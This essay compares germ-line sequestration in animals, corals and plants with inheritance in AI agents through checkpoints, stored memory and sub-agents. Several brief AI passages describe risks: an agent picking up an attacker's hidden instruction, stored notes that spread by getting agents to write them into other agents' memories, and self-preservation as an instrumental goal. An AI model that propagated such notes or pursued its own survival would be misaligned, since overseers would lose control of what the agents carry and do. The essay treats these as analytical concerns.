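# Continually learning and self-spawning AI agents as organisms without a sequestered germ line

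## Germ line, body and sterile worker, in organisms and in AI systems

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It may read files, write and run code, or start other agents to do part of the work. During a task, an agent can pick up a lot that its developer didn't supply, such as the layout of a customer's database, a method that worked, or an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page. In the simplest arrangement, later agents inherit none of this. Each starts from the same trained model, and whatever an agent picked up disappears when its run ends.

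In humans and many other animals, only eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them pass hereditary changes to offspring. Changes in the body's other cells are lost when the animal dies. In a colony of ants or bees, the queen reproduces and most workers do not. Writers on AI have likened the running copies of a model to body cells or sterile workers. This comparison may not hold for much longer, because developers now give agents stored notes that later sessions read, train some models further while they are in use, and let agents launch other agents. Many organisms also lack a sealed-off line of reproductive cells, and biologists have worked out and partly tested the consequences.

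### Weismann's barrier

In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed a theory of heredity called pangenesis, in which every part of the body gives off tiny particles, or gemmules, that collect in the reproductive organs and enter the eggs or sperm. A change in a parent's liver could then alter the liver's gemmules and, through them, the child. The German zoologist August Weismann argued against any such transfer from the body to the germ cells, in an 1885 essay and at length in an 1892 book. He held that each generation of germ cells passes hereditary material to the next and also produces a body, but that the body does not influence the germ cells in return.

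The germ line is the cells whose descendants become eggs, sperm or other reproductive cells, and the soma is the rest of the body. The one-way relation between them is called the Weismann barrier. *Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?* (Vadlamudi and Aanen, 2025) adds a refinement from the biologist David Haig, who divided the path of cells from parent to offspring into an early stretch, whose cells have both body cells and reproductive cells among their descendants, and a later stretch, whose cells produce only reproductive cells. A mutation can reach offspring only if it arises in one of these two stretches; mutations in cells off the path are called somatic.

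The future germ cells of a human embryo become distinct several weeks after fertilisation, according to Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*. From then on, the cells that will form the liver and the cells that will become eggs or sperm belong to separate lineages. Suppose that forty years later a liver cell miscopies one letter of its DNA as it divides. Its descendants inherit the mutation and may come to occupy a patch of the liver. If the mutation speeds up division, the patch may grow into a tumour. But no descendant of a liver cell becomes an egg or a sperm, so the mutation dies with the person. The same error in the first days after fertilisation, before the lineages separated, could have ended up in both the liver and the reproductive cells.

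Experiments support the claim that the body cannot replace a lost germ line, at least in some species. Howe and colleagues describe experiments that removed the cells that would have founded the germ line from sea urchin embryos at the 16-cell stage and from embryos of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* at the eight-cell stage. The animals otherwise developed normally, but their gonads contained no eggs or sperm. Mice cannot replace a lost germ line either. Some starfish, by contrast, can regrow their gonads, and in plants, corals and many other organisms the tissue that builds the body also produces reproductive cells.

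Even where the barrier exists, it blocks less than its name suggests. Weismann himself allowed that nutrition could alter the germ cells, but he denied that a change in a parent's body could produce the *corresponding* change in the offspring, as when a blacksmith's exercise gives his children strong arms. That older idea, the inheritance of acquired characters, is called Lamarckian after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Allard, Bline and Le Goff (2021), in *Weismann Barrier*, use Weismann's own writings to question whether the barrier should be a basic tenet of biology. The barrier also has at least one exception, in the worm *C. elegans*. The John Templeton Foundation's *worms that can change their evolutionary fate* reports that signals from the worm's nerve cells raise or lower the amounts of certain small RNA molecules, which enter the germ cells and change how genes work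 there and in the next generation. A worm's experience can therefore affect its offspring, but this mechanism does not give a mutation in a human liver a way to reach a child.

### How selection shapes a worker that leaves no offspring

Darwin and Weismann both recognised that insect colonies divide reproduction much as bodies do, but among individuals instead of cells. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler named such colonies "superorganisms" in 1911. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) makes the usual comparison of workers to the body's somatic cells, as specialists that do not reproduce but that the colony cannot function without.

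This raises an obvious difficulty. Natural selection favours traits whose bearers leave more offspring, so how could it ever have produced the traits of an animal that leaves none? The answer is kin selection, an idea that Darwin had in outline, that William Hamilton put into mathematical form in 1964 and that John Maynard Smith named in the same year. A gene can spread through the reproduction of relatives who carry copies of it. Hamilton's rule states the condition as

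*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper in reproduction, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is their relatedness, the probability that the two share a given gene by descent. For a worker the comparison comes down to siblings raised against offspring forgone. If the queen has mated with one male for life, a worker is related by one half to its full siblings and by one half to any offspring it might have had (leaving aside complications in the genetics of ants, bees and wasps). A gene for sterile helping then gains whenever the help produces more siblings than the worker would have had young. Howe and colleagues note that colonies with sterile workers evolved only under this kind of strict monogamy. The cells of a body that grew from one fertilised egg are nearly identical genetically, with *r* close to 1, and the same reasoning explains why a liver cell can "afford" to have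 no descendants beyond the body.

Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, work the logic through for a colony with one queen and entirely sterile workers. They start from reproductive value, the probability that a gene picked at random from the distant future traces its ancestry to a given class of individuals today. For queens this is 1 and for workers it is 0. A colony's contribution to the next generation therefore depends on the queen's genes alone, and the change that selection produces in the average genetic value *p* of the population is

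Δ*p* = Cov(*w*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is the expected reproductive success of colony *i* and *p*ᵢ the genetic value of its queen. In words, a gene spreads if the queens that carry it head the more successful colonies.

The equation does not require the queen to use the gene. Twyman and Gardner include a case in which the workers' genes alone determine everything about the colony. For example, a gene might make workers better at guarding the nest. Colonies with good guards produce more new queens, and because the queen is related to her workers, those new queens tend to carry the gene too. Selection therefore improves the guarding even though the guards have no descendants. This works even when relatedness is very low, as long as it is above zero. If the queen were unrelated to her workers, well-guarded colonies would still do better, but selection would not spread the genes for guarding.

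Complete sterility of this kind is rare. Twyman and Gardner cite it only for some stingless bees and some ants, and in many other species the workers can still lay eggs that become males. In the idealised case, selection can shape workers because they carry genes that the queen also carries, but nothing that happens to a worker enters the colony's inheritance. If a new mutation arises in one worker's cells, for example, the queen has no copy of it, so relatedness at that position in the genome is zero and the mutation is lost when the worker dies.

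### Checkpoints and instances

A language model is a neural network, which consists largely of a long list of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the network turns the text it receives into the text it produces. During training, software sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time, over a huge quantity of text and practice tasks, so that the output improves by some measure. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. To use a model, a company loads a checkpoint onto its computers and runs many copies, called instances. Each instance has its own context, which is the text available to it at that moment, including the user's request, any documents it has opened and its own output so far. An agent can also start another instance, called a sub-agent, and give it instructions.

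The context strongly affects what an instance does next. Ordinarily it has no effect on the weights. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes a deployed model as frozen. When the session closes, the context is gone unless someone or something has stored it, and the checkpoint is exactly what it was. The comparison with biology then looks like this:

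| | Animal body | Insect colony | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the inheritance | Germ line | Queen | Checkpoint |
| Does the work | Soma | Sterile workers | Instances, including sub-agents |
| Where heritable change enters | Mutation in the germ line | Mutation in the germ line of the queen or her mate | Training |
| What is lost | A liver cell's mutation | A worker's own mutation | What an instance took in through its context |

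An early form of the comparison predates today's large language models. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) argued that evolutionary pressures on easily copied programs would favour "software superorganisms" comparable to the social insects. These programs included brain emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, he pointed out that an emulation's owner could save its state regularly, find the point at which it worked best, and run copies from there, much as developers now run many instances of an AI model from one checkpoint.

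Kin selection has a counterpart in AI systems. Developers decide which models to keep and build on partly by watching how running copies perform, and bturtel argues in *Darwin's LLMs* that this process copies the pattern of weights that made a model attractive. If the instances of one checkpoint write unusually reliable code, the developer has a reason to derive the next model from that checkpoint. Reliable coding then spreads without any instance passing anything on, much as good guarding by sterile workers spreads through the queen's offspring.

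The correspondence is loose in places. A liver cell's DNA mutates and its daughter cells inherit the changes, whereas a frozen instance never changes its weights, so it is more thoroughly sterile in this respect. An instance also has no development, because it runs directly on the stored weights, while a fertilised egg has to build a body. *Machine Zygote* (2026) describes an experimental agent that is closer to biology on this point. Its inherited "germline vector" sets the parameters of a process that constructs the agent's working part, rather than controlling the newborn agent itself.

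Papers also differ in where they draw these lines. *Task Ecologies* treats the whole trained model as the organism. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a lineage of instances that inherit the same probabilities of acting in an aligned or a self-directed way, but act independently of one another. Both choices are reasonable, just as one can count the ants in a nest or count the nest. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) presents its evolutionary framing as a conceptual lens rather than a tested empirical claim, and the same is true of the table above.

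### Lewontin's conditions and a test of sterility

Natural selection requires three conditions. Members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in the ways the parents differed (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others because of those differences (differences in reproduction). The geneticist Richard Lewontin published this list in 1970, and it does not mention genes or even living things. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the conditions to legal systems and car designs as well as to AI agents. This breadth is useful, but it also makes the conditions easy to meet. Car designs meet them, for example, without giving us reason to expect that cars will defend their lineage.

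Whole AI models plausibly meet these conditions already. New models inherit weights, architecture or training data from older ones, models differ from one another, and developers build on some and abandon others. *Task Ecologies* states this as a formal proposition, assuming each condition holds over the period in question. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) likewise finds generations, in the geneticist's sense, where developers specialise models, retrain them on one another's output or average their weights.

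Instances of a single checkpoint vary because their contexts differ. They could also differ in reproduction, since a user may start more agents of a kind that worked well. But they lack heredity. If one instance finds a clever method or picks up a malicious instruction, later instances start without it.

A cell, worker or AI instance is therefore sterile if changes that arise in it do not alter what later units start from. For a liver cell, the later units are the next generation of bodies, each of which starts from a fertilised egg. The cell passes its mutations to daughter cells in the same liver, but not to the next generation. For a worker, the later units are new colonies. For an AI instance, they are later instances, which start from any stored memory, code and standing instructions as well as the weights. An instance can therefore be sterile with respect to its weights but still pass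 on changes through its memory.

When an AI system passes on what it has learned, its successors inherit acquired traits, which Weismann ruled out for animals. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls AI evolution Darwinian when selection works among existing variants, and Lamarckian when later models or agents inherit learned improvements. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also uses "Lamarckian" for agents that hand their memories to successors. Researchers disagree about how close current systems are to evolving dangerously. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defend their warning against a critic who considers it overstated.

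The test does not depend on whether anyone copies the unit, because copying and inheriting a change can each happen without the other. If a company starts a million exact copies of one checkpoint, no acquired change has passed to any of them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case from experiments with small models that copied their own weights. Mutations in the weights tended to break the copying. Some populations deteriorated until they collapsed, and others switched mutation off altogether, which no biological organism can do. The survivors kept replicating but had stopped evolving. The models were tiny by current standards, so the experiments are little evidence of how a large one would fare, but they show that replication can continue without heritable variation. In a passage quoted in *Shulman On Superorgs*, Shulman proposed using copying to prevent inheritance,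 by replacing each working copy after a short time with a fresh copy of the same saved state, so that its values have no chance to drift. An instance can also pass on a change without ever being copied, by writing a note into a file that later instances read, which alters their starting point.

Whether a unit is sterile does not depend on whether it *wants* to be copied, which is disputed for AI systems. *The Selfish Machine* recounts the view of the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun that AI systems have no reason to develop drives for dominance, because natural selection did not produce them. One reply is that self-preservation helps with almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue it without any evolutionary history. Selection can act without such drives. Within the body, it favours tumour cells, although they want nothing. The model in *The Coevolution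 and Coexistence of Humans and AI* likewise does not require AI systems to reason about their own survival. If a stored note makes agents more likely to write it into other agents' memories, it will tend to spread, regardless of what the agents prefer or whether they have preferences at all.

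## Plants, corals and other organisms that reproduce from body tissue

A human liver cell is sterile by this test, but many cells in a coral or an oak tree are not. The cells that build a coral's polyps or a tree's branches also give rise to eggs, sperm or whole new individuals, so a mutation in one of them can reach the next generation. Sequestration, the separation of the germ line from the soma, is a matter of degree. Some species complete it within the first few cell divisions of the embryo, some complete it much later, and some repeat it throughout adult life.

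### The germ track

In *Transposable elements* (2016), Haig calls the path from parent to offspring the germ track. A cell is on the germ track if its descendants can still include reproductive cells. Haig calls the early stretch, which also supplies body cells, the germ-stem, and reserves the word "germline" for the later stretch. Sequestration is the passage from germ-stem to germline.

The worm *C. elegans* is the simplest example of the scheme. The fertilised egg divides unequally, and one daughter cell founds part of the body while the other stays on the germ track. The germ-track cell divides this way three more times, and the one left after the fourth division, called P4, produces only germ cells. A mutation in the fertilised egg can therefore reach both the worm's body and its offspring, while a mutation in P4 can reach only the offspring, and a mutation in a body-founding cell is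 not inherited.

The germ-stem lasts for four cell divisions in this worm, but the scheme allows it to last longer. In planarian flatworms, adult stem cells called neoblasts renew the body and can also turn into germ cells, so Haig places them on the germ track. According to Haig, Weismann's mature theory did not depend on early separation of the germ line from the body, and Weismann recognised that many organisms derive their germ cells from body cells.

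The scheme also exposes an ambiguity in the term "somatic mutation". If the soma is everything off the germ track, a mutation in a neoblast is not somatic. Researchers who study plants and corals use the term more widely, for any mutation that arises in body tissue after fertilisation, including in stem cells that may later produce eggs or sperm. Offspring can inherit a somatic mutation in this wider sense but, by definition, not in the narrow one.

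Burian (2021), in *Does Shoot Apical Meristem Function as the Germline*, compares when different animals specify their germ cells. Chickens do so when the embryo has about 300 cells. Mice do so before or during gastrulation, when the embryo folds into layers, and the axolotl, a salamander, does so after it. Annelid worms and echinoderms (the group that includes starfish and sea urchins) specify theirs after the embryo stage. Some flatworms, sponges and cnidarians (corals, jellyfish and their relatives) keep producing new germ cells from stem cells throughout adulthood.

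The date of germ-line separation can depend on what one counts as separation. Burian dates the specification of germ cells in the frog *Xenopus* to the 32-cell embryo, whereas Haig describes a germ line that separates from the future gut lining only in the late gastrula. In sea urchins, the cells that later give rise to the germ line are already set apart in the embryo and at first do not divide, but Burian classes them as multipotent, meaning that they can still produce other tissues.

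### Eggs, sperm, cuttings and fragments

A somatic mutation can reach a new individual by two routes. The first is sexual reproduction. A stem cell in a growing branch mutates, and its descendants form the branch's tissues and, later, its eggs or sperm. Most new mutations are on only one of a cell's two copies of a chromosome, so about half of the eggs or sperm from a mutated cell carry the mutation. The shuffling of chromosomes as eggs and sperm form also puts the mutation into new combinations with other genes.

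The second route involves no eggs or sperm. A gardener's cutting takes root, a strawberry plant sends out a runner, or a storm breaks off a branch of coral that reattaches and grows. The new individual starts from a group of body cells and inherits whatever mutations they carry, in the same combinations. Reusch, Baums and Werner report in *Evolution via somatic genetic variation in modular species* (2021) that about 40% of plant families reproduce this way.

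Clonal reproduction makes it unclear what counts as one organism, so biologists distinguish between genets and ramets. A genet is the whole clone, everything that has grown from one fertilised egg. A ramet is one physically separate module of it, such as a single coral colony or a rooted shoot of seagrass. Reusch and colleagues estimate that a large plant or coral genet has more than a million modules and a trillion cells at a single site.

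A mutation that ruins a vital organ kills an animal with one body, but in a clone it may kill only one ramet while the rest of the genet survives. A ramet with a helpful mutation can branch and spread while its neighbours dwindle. Ramets within one genet can therefore meet Lewontin's three conditions: they vary, pass on their differences and multiply at different rates. It is less clear how often they do so in practice. Most somatic mutations probably have little or no effect, and Reusch and colleagues cite work on colonies of bryozoans, small filter-feeding animals, that found no heritable differences in traits among modules.

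| Organism | When cells that produce only reproductive cells appear | Can body tissue grow into a new individual? |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | After four divisions of the germ-stem | No |
| Chicken, mouse | In the embryo | No |
| Axolotl | In the embryo, after gastrulation | No |
| Planarian flatworms | Throughout adult life | Yes, by splitting |
| *Hydra* (a freshwater polyp) | Throughout adult life | Yes, by budding |
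| Reef corals | Apparently throughout adult life | Yes, by budding and fragments |
| Trees | Around flowering, though their lineage may separate earlier | Often, by cuttings or suckers |
| Seagrass | Around flowering, though their lineage may separate earlier | Yes, by creeping stems |

An organism can accumulate few mutations even if it doesn't sequester a germ line. Reusch and colleagues note that fungi set aside no germ line, yet some fungi and plants have much less somatic variation than biologists had expected, which suggests that they have other ways of keeping mutation rates low.

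### Mutations in coral parents and their young

To show that an animal passes on somatic mutations, researchers have to find the same mutation in part of a parent's body and in its young. This is difficult in most corals because sperm from another colony fertilises the eggs and adds thousands of genetic differences. Vasquez Kuntz, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *Inheritance of somatic mutations by animal offspring*, avoided this problem by chance. In 2018 they collected eggs from a colony of elkhorn coral, *Acropora palmata*, in Curaçao, and nearly all of the eggs began to develop without sperm from a genetically different colony.

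The team took ten samples from the parent colony and one from each of its five nearest neighbours, all within 2.25 metres. They tested 19,696 sites with a genotyping array, a chip that reads DNA letters at fixed positions, and found that all six colonies were ramets of one genet. They counted a difference as a somatic mutation if it appeared in only a minority of the samples, and found 268. They raised the larvae for four months and genotyped 41 juveniles. Eleven had a father from Florida, whose sperm the team had added to some of the eggs, and 30 had genes from the Curaçao genet alone.

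Half of the 268 mutations (134) appeared in at least one of the 30 juveniles, though each juvenile carried between 11 and 50 of them (4 to 19%). Twenty-eight juveniles came from self-fertilisation and two from eggs that developed without sperm, but in every case the parent's chromosomes had been reshuffled as in sexual reproduction. These mutations had therefore passed through single egg or sperm cells into healthy young animals.

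Some of the 134 mutations are stronger evidence than others. In 86 of them, a site with two matching copies in the rest of the clone had gained a new letter on one copy. Genotyping errors aside, a juvenile could hardly have acquired the same new letter unless it descended from a mutated cell. In 47 others, the mutated tissue had lost one of two versions that the rest of the clone still had. Self-fertilisation can produce the same pattern in juveniles without any mutation. If a parent has two versions of a site, each self-fertilised offspring has a one-in-four chance of receiving two copies of a given version, so the chance that at least one of 28 offspring does is over 99.9%. The juveniles appeared to inherit 94% of the losses but only 39.6% of the gains, and the figure for gains is more informative.

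The array itself is also open to some doubt. The team rechecked ten sites by a separate method and confirmed two, each of which matched a mutation in one of the neighbouring colonies. Vasquez Kuntz and colleagues reply that they could not choose the ten sites at random, and that the array's known error rate of at most 0.5% is well below the 1.4% of sites they classed as mutated. Transmission seems well supported for a few mutations, but the 50% figure is much less certain. Daniel Schoen, an evolutionary biologist who did not take part in the study, told The Scientist (*Corals Upend Longstanding Idea About Genetic Inheritance*) that he knew of no earlier report in an animal. But others had already reported apparent somatic mutations in coral gametes or young, though from small numbers of mutations, and one team had looked for them in gametes and found none.

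López-Nandam, Albright and colleagues (2023), in *Mutations in coral soma and sperm imply lifelong stem cell renewal*, approached the question from the parent's side in a related species, *Acropora hyacinthus*. They brought three colonies from Palau to a laboratory in California and broke off branches about twenty minutes before spawning. Each branch released its eggs and sperm into its own container. They then sequenced the whole genome of each branch and sperm sample twice and kept only the variants that appeared both times. This removed more than 90% of the apparent mutations, which shows how noisy a single sequencing run can be.

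In seven matched pairs of coral branch and sperm, an average of 26% of the mutations found in only one branch also appeared in that branch's sperm. The sperm should have shared none of these mutations if the coral had set aside its germ line in the embryo, as a mouse does, and nearly all of them if ordinary body cells turned into sperm. López-Nandam and colleagues conclude that a line of stem cells keeps producing both body cells and germ cells throughout the colony's life. A mutation in a stem cell can end up in both, a mutation in a specialised body cell stays in the branch, and a mutation in a committed germ cell appears only in the sperm. Mutations found only in the sperm outnumbered the shared ones.

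If the shared mutations had come from stem cells or germ cells accidentally included in the tissue samples, they should have been rarer in the diluted branch samples than in the sperm. Instead, the team found that they tended to be more common in the branch samples, with only a weak correlation between the two frequencies. The team also think they missed some mutated copies in the sperm, so the true share may be somewhat above 26%. They estimate that the lack of an embryonic germ line increases the number of new variants in a colony's sperm by 66%.

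The two coral studies describe their findings differently. Vasquez Kuntz and colleagues describe somatic mutations that cross Weismann's barrier. López-Nandam and colleagues insist that nothing in their data passes from soma to sperm, and that the stem cell line fits classical theory. In Haig's terms, the stem cells belong to the germ-stem, which in these corals never ends. In either description, a mutation that arises in an adult coral can reach its young. It can also affect the parent first, because polyps damaged by a stem-cell mutation may die before they spawn.

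### Drift between modules in seagrass, coral and orange trees

A mutation starts in one cell, so the tissue around it is at first a mosaic of mutated and unmutated cells. Whether the mutation ever spreads throughout a ramet depends heavily on how many cells each new module starts from. Reusch and colleagues draw on a 2020 study by Yu and colleagues of the seagrass *Zostera marina*, which spreads by underground stems. Each new shoot starts from a small subset of the parent's cells. This bottleneck changes the proportions of mutated and unmutated cells by chance, a process Yu and colleagues call somatic genetic drift.

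A simple calculation shows how strongly the number of founding cells matters. Suppose that a share *p* of the cells at a growing tip carry a mutation that makes no difference to growth, and that *n* cells, drawn at random, found the next module. The chance that the new module is uniform, with the mutation in all of its cells or in none, is

*p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If half of the cells carry the mutation, the chance that a new module's founding cells all carry it or all lack it is 1 for a single founder, one quarter for three founders, and practically zero for a hundred. A module's mixture can be measured by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of its cells that carry the mutation. With *n* founding cells, the expected value of this measure is multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* at each branching. After ten branchings, less than 2% of the original mixture remains with three founding cells, compared with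 about 90% with a hundred.

*Mosaic Accumulation of Somatic Genetic Variation and Estimates of Age* (Conn, Renton and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new seagrass module grows from three or four of the 7 to 12 apical stem cells. Mutations therefore quickly become fixed, meaning that every cell of the module carries them. In a later study, Yu and colleagues found that fixed mutations build up at a steady rate, and used that rate to date very old seagrass clones. Once mutations are fixed, ramets of one genet differ from one another as separate individuals do, and selection can act on the differences.

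Conn and colleagues tested whether elkhorn coral behaves in the same way. They sequenced seven colonies of known age (six, eight or ten years), which a restoration programme had raised from spawn, and one much older colony. They found many mutations, and more in older colonies, but none was fixed. More than 85% appeared in only one sample. Along a branch of another colony, the genetic difference between two samples was almost unrelated to the distance between them. They suggest that a large pool of stem cells founds each new polyp, which would make drift very slow, though dormant stem cells or strong selection against mutations could also contribute. They calibrated a clock on mosaic mutations instead, and it gave the old colony an age of about 81 years, whereas an earlier method had given 228 years or more.

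The absence of fixed mutations is hard to reconcile with the 2022 study of the same species, in which the array showed all 268 mutations as fixed or nearly fixed in their samples. Arrays tend to miss rare variants, so the two methods should detect different mutations, but that does not explain why deep sequencing found no fixed ones. The lack of fixed mutations does not rule out inheritance, because an egg or sperm develops from one cell, which can carry a mutation present in only a minority of the polyp's cells.

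Even without fixation, a coral colony may vary greatly in its genetic makeup. *Adaptive Potential of Intracolonial Genetic Variability in Coral Populations* cites an estimate of 100 million somatic mutations in a typical 30-centimetre colony of branching coral, including those in the algae that live in its tissue.

In sweet orange, people do the copying. The US National Science Foundation's catalogue entry for *Inheritance of somatic mutations by animal offspring* reprints the abstract of a study of one 149-year-old tree and the wider clone. Researchers identified more than 12,000 somatic mutations in the tree and 28,000 across 199 clonally related trees. Unlike the mutations in the elkhorn colonies, those in the old tree followed its branching pattern, so branches that had separated more recently shared more mutations. A grower who propagates a new tree from one branch copies that branch's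 mutations but not those found only in other branches.

### Whether plants set a germ line apart early

The orange study concerns clonal copies. Biologists disagree more than textbooks suggest about whether plants also pass somatic mutations freely into pollen and seeds. The usual view is that plants have no germ line, or form one only when they flower. In *Do plants have a segregated germline?*, Lanfear (2018) collected statements of this view from 42 papers and argued that the evidence behind them is thin.

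His argument depends on the difference between differentiation and segregation. A cell differentiates when it becomes visibly specialised, and plant germ cells do this late, just before flowers form. A cell lineage is segregated when no other lineage can contribute cells to it. A differentiated lineage is normally segregated too, but a lineage can be segregated for years before it looks any different. Plant cells hardly move, so a few cells at a growing tip could stay apart from those that build leaves and wood, and become germ cells only just before flowering. The late appearance of germ cells therefore shows only the latest time at which segregation could have happened.

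Two well-known facts seem to count against Lanfear's suggestion that plants could have an early germ line. A plant can grow flowers from almost any tissue, and cells from a neighbouring layer sometimes invade the layer of the growing tip that produces reproductive cells. Lanfear answers that in both cases the plant may be repairing its germ line, replacing it from other tissue after, say, an animal has eaten the shoot. Different flowers on one plant could then have germ lines of different ages. Experiments with chimeric plants, whose cells are of two genetic types, limit his suggestion more. They show that the embryos of a handful of small, short-lived species contain no cells that produce only reproductive tissue. These species must therefore segregate the germ line after the embryo stage, but they could still do so well before flowering.

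The most direct evidence for Lanfear's view comes from thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*. Researchers treated its shoot tips with a dye that becomes visible only after a cell divides. Most cells soon lit up, then faded as further divisions diluted the dye. A few first lit up around the start of flowering, suggesting that they had not divided until then. If further work confirms this, those cells would be a germ line set apart early. Lanfear presents this as limited evidence from one species.

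He is more confident of a weaker claim, that many plants have a "functional germline", a lineage that divides slowly and gives rise to the reproductive cells but also produces body tissue. Burian's review explains how such a lineage works. Each shoot has a small dome of dividing cells at its tip, called the shoot apical meristem, and all the parts above ground grow from these domes. Only three or four cells at the surface of the dome's centre act as true stem cells, and they divide rarely. When one does, one daughter usually stays in the centre and the other moves outwards, where it divides several more times before its descendants specialise. If each outward-moving cell goes through ten rounds of division, one stem-cell division supplies about a thousand cells of leaf and stem. The plant can therefore grow very large while the lineage that leads to its seeds copies its DNA only a few times.

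Starting a side branch adds few cell divisions to the lineage. Near each young leaf, a few cells of the meristem stop dividing, in some trees for years, until they form a bud. The new branch therefore starts from cells only a few divisions removed from the parent tip, however long the stem between them has grown.

Burian cites low estimates of cell divisions per generation: 34 to 50 for annual plants such as *Arabidopsis* and maize, about 100 for a 50-year-old tree, and 135 for a spruce 76 metres tall. About 150 divisions precede the sperm of a 20-year-old man, who has a fully sequestered germ line. The comparison is rough because the plant figures count stem-cell divisions but not those that build the flower. But if most mutations are copying errors, a tree with no sequestered germ line may pass on about as few new mutations as an animal that has one.

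Sequencing has only partly confirmed this. In Burian's review, several studies of long-lived plants found fewer somatic mutations than the plants' age and size would suggest, while others pointed to higher rates. Another abstract in the National Science Foundation's entry reports that *Arabidopsis* shoots accumulate somatic mutations at four to five times the germ-line rate. The lower germ-line rate fits a protected lineage of some kind but does not show whether that lineage is segregated or merely slow to divide.

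There is also evidence that mutations arising during growth reach seeds. Reusch and colleagues cite two recent sequencing studies as direct evidence, one of them on the oak genome. The same entry describes experiments with the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus* that tested for effects on offspring. Researchers pollinated some flowers with their own pollen and others with pollen from a different stem of the same plant. Only the single-flower crosses can produce seeds with two copies of a mutation found in just one stem, so any consistent difference between the two groups of offspring points to mutations that arose as the stems grew. Such differences appeared in two experiments, and several groups from the single-flower crosses did better than those from the crosses between stems, which suggests that some of the mutations were beneficial.

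The monkeyflower result shows that mutations acquired during growth can affect the next generation, but it does not answer Lanfear's question of whether the germ line separates early or late. A germ line that separated early would still grow along with each stem and acquire mutations of its own. Lanfear proposes sequencing leaves and pollen from several branches of one tree and working out how the samples are related. If the germ line separates late, the pollen from each branch should be most closely related to the leaves beside it. If it separates early, all the pollen samples should group together, apart from all the leaves. López-Nandam and colleagues' comparison of branches and sperm is much the same test in corals.

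Lanfear expects plant groups to differ in whether they separate a germ line from the rest of the body early on. Ferns, for example, cannot do so, because everything that grows from a tip, including the spores, descends from a single stem cell there. Any mutation in that cell passes to everything the tip later produces.

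## Selection among cell lineages, and why many animals seal off the germ line

Most growing tissues contain several stem cells, or many thousands, and a mutation in one creates two cell lines that may grow at different rates. Competition between such lines is called cell-lineage selection. It doesn't arise among the stem cells at a fern's tip, because there is only one. Where body tissue supplies eggs, sperm or cuttings, the faster-growing line also supplies more of the next generation, even if it harms the body. One well-known theory holds that many animals set their germ cells apart early to limit this danger. There are other theories, and each has to account for the plants and corals that do without early separation.

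### One equation for two levels of selection

A mutation in stem cells can spread in two ways. Bodies that carry it may leave more offspring than bodies that lack it, or the mutated cells may outgrow the other cells inside each body and so produce more of its eggs and sperm. These two effects can oppose each other. In the early 1970s the population geneticist George Price published an equation that adds them up:

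Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) + E(*w*ᵢ Δ*z*ᵢ)

The subscript *i* refers to one body, and *z*ᵢ is the share of mutated cells among the cells that founded it. The average of *z*ᵢ over all bodies is *z̄*, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average from one generation to the next. *w*ᵢ is the body's number of offspring divided by the population average. Δ*z*ᵢ is the change within the body, which is the mutated share among the reproductive cells it passes on, minus *z*ᵢ. E is the average over all bodies. Cov, the covariance, measures how much *w*ᵢ and *z*ᵢ rise and fall together, and it is negative if bodies with more mutated cells leave fewer offspring.

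The first term therefore measures selection between bodies, and the second measures change within them. The equation given earlier for colonies with sterile workers has only the first term, because no change among the workers reaches the next queens.

An invented example shows how large the second term can become. Suppose a mutated line makes up 1% of a body's stem cells and grows 5% faster than the rest in each cycle of division. After *t* cycles its share is

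0.01 × 1.05ᵗ / (0.99 + 0.01 × 1.05ᵗ)

If we ignore sex and assume that each offspring grows from a copy of one parental cell, a body that sets its germ cells apart after 5 cycles passes the mutation to about 1.3% of its offspring, while a body that draws on the same stem cells after 100 cycles passes it to 57%.

The mutation could also be harmful. If a fully mutated body leaves 20% fewer offspring and a partly mutated body loses in proportion, a body that ends up 57% mutated leaves about 11% fewer. In a population where half of the bodies start with the mutation in 1% of their stem cells and the other half lack it, the average share is 0.5%. If all of them form their reproductive cells after 100 cycles, the first term is about −0.0003 and the second is about +0.263. The average share rises to almost 27% in one generation, although the mutation harms every body that carries it. Selection between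 bodies has little effect because the bodies started out nearly alike.

If the bodies set their germ cells apart after 5 cycles instead, the mutated line still takes over much of the body and leaves it with fewer offspring. The first term is unchanged, but the second shrinks roughly two hundredfold, to about +0.0013.

### Offspring that start from one cell or from many

The fate of the harmful mutation then depends on how the offspring start. A bottleneck is a stage at which a new organism starts from very little inherited material, at the narrowest a single cell. If every offspring in the late-separating population grows from one cell, about 27% of the new bodies consist entirely of mutated cells and the rest have none. The mutated cells in a fully mutated body have no slower cells to outgrow, so the second term is zero unless new mutations arise. The first term is now about −0.04, because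 the bodies differ as much as possible. The mutated share falls to about 23% in the next generation and to less than 4% after ten generations.

A body that reproduces by breaking off pieces of thousands of cells gives each piece roughly its own mixture, and the mutated line goes on growing from the share it had already reached. The contrast is clearest if bodies reproduce often. Let each body do so after 20 cycles, and follow the descendants of one body that began with the mutation in 1% of its stem cells:

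| Generation | Total cycles | Mutated share passed on, one-cell offspring | Mutated share passed on, large fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 40 | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 60 | 1.7% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 80 | 1.4% | 33.4% |
| 5 | 100 | 1.1% | 57.1% |

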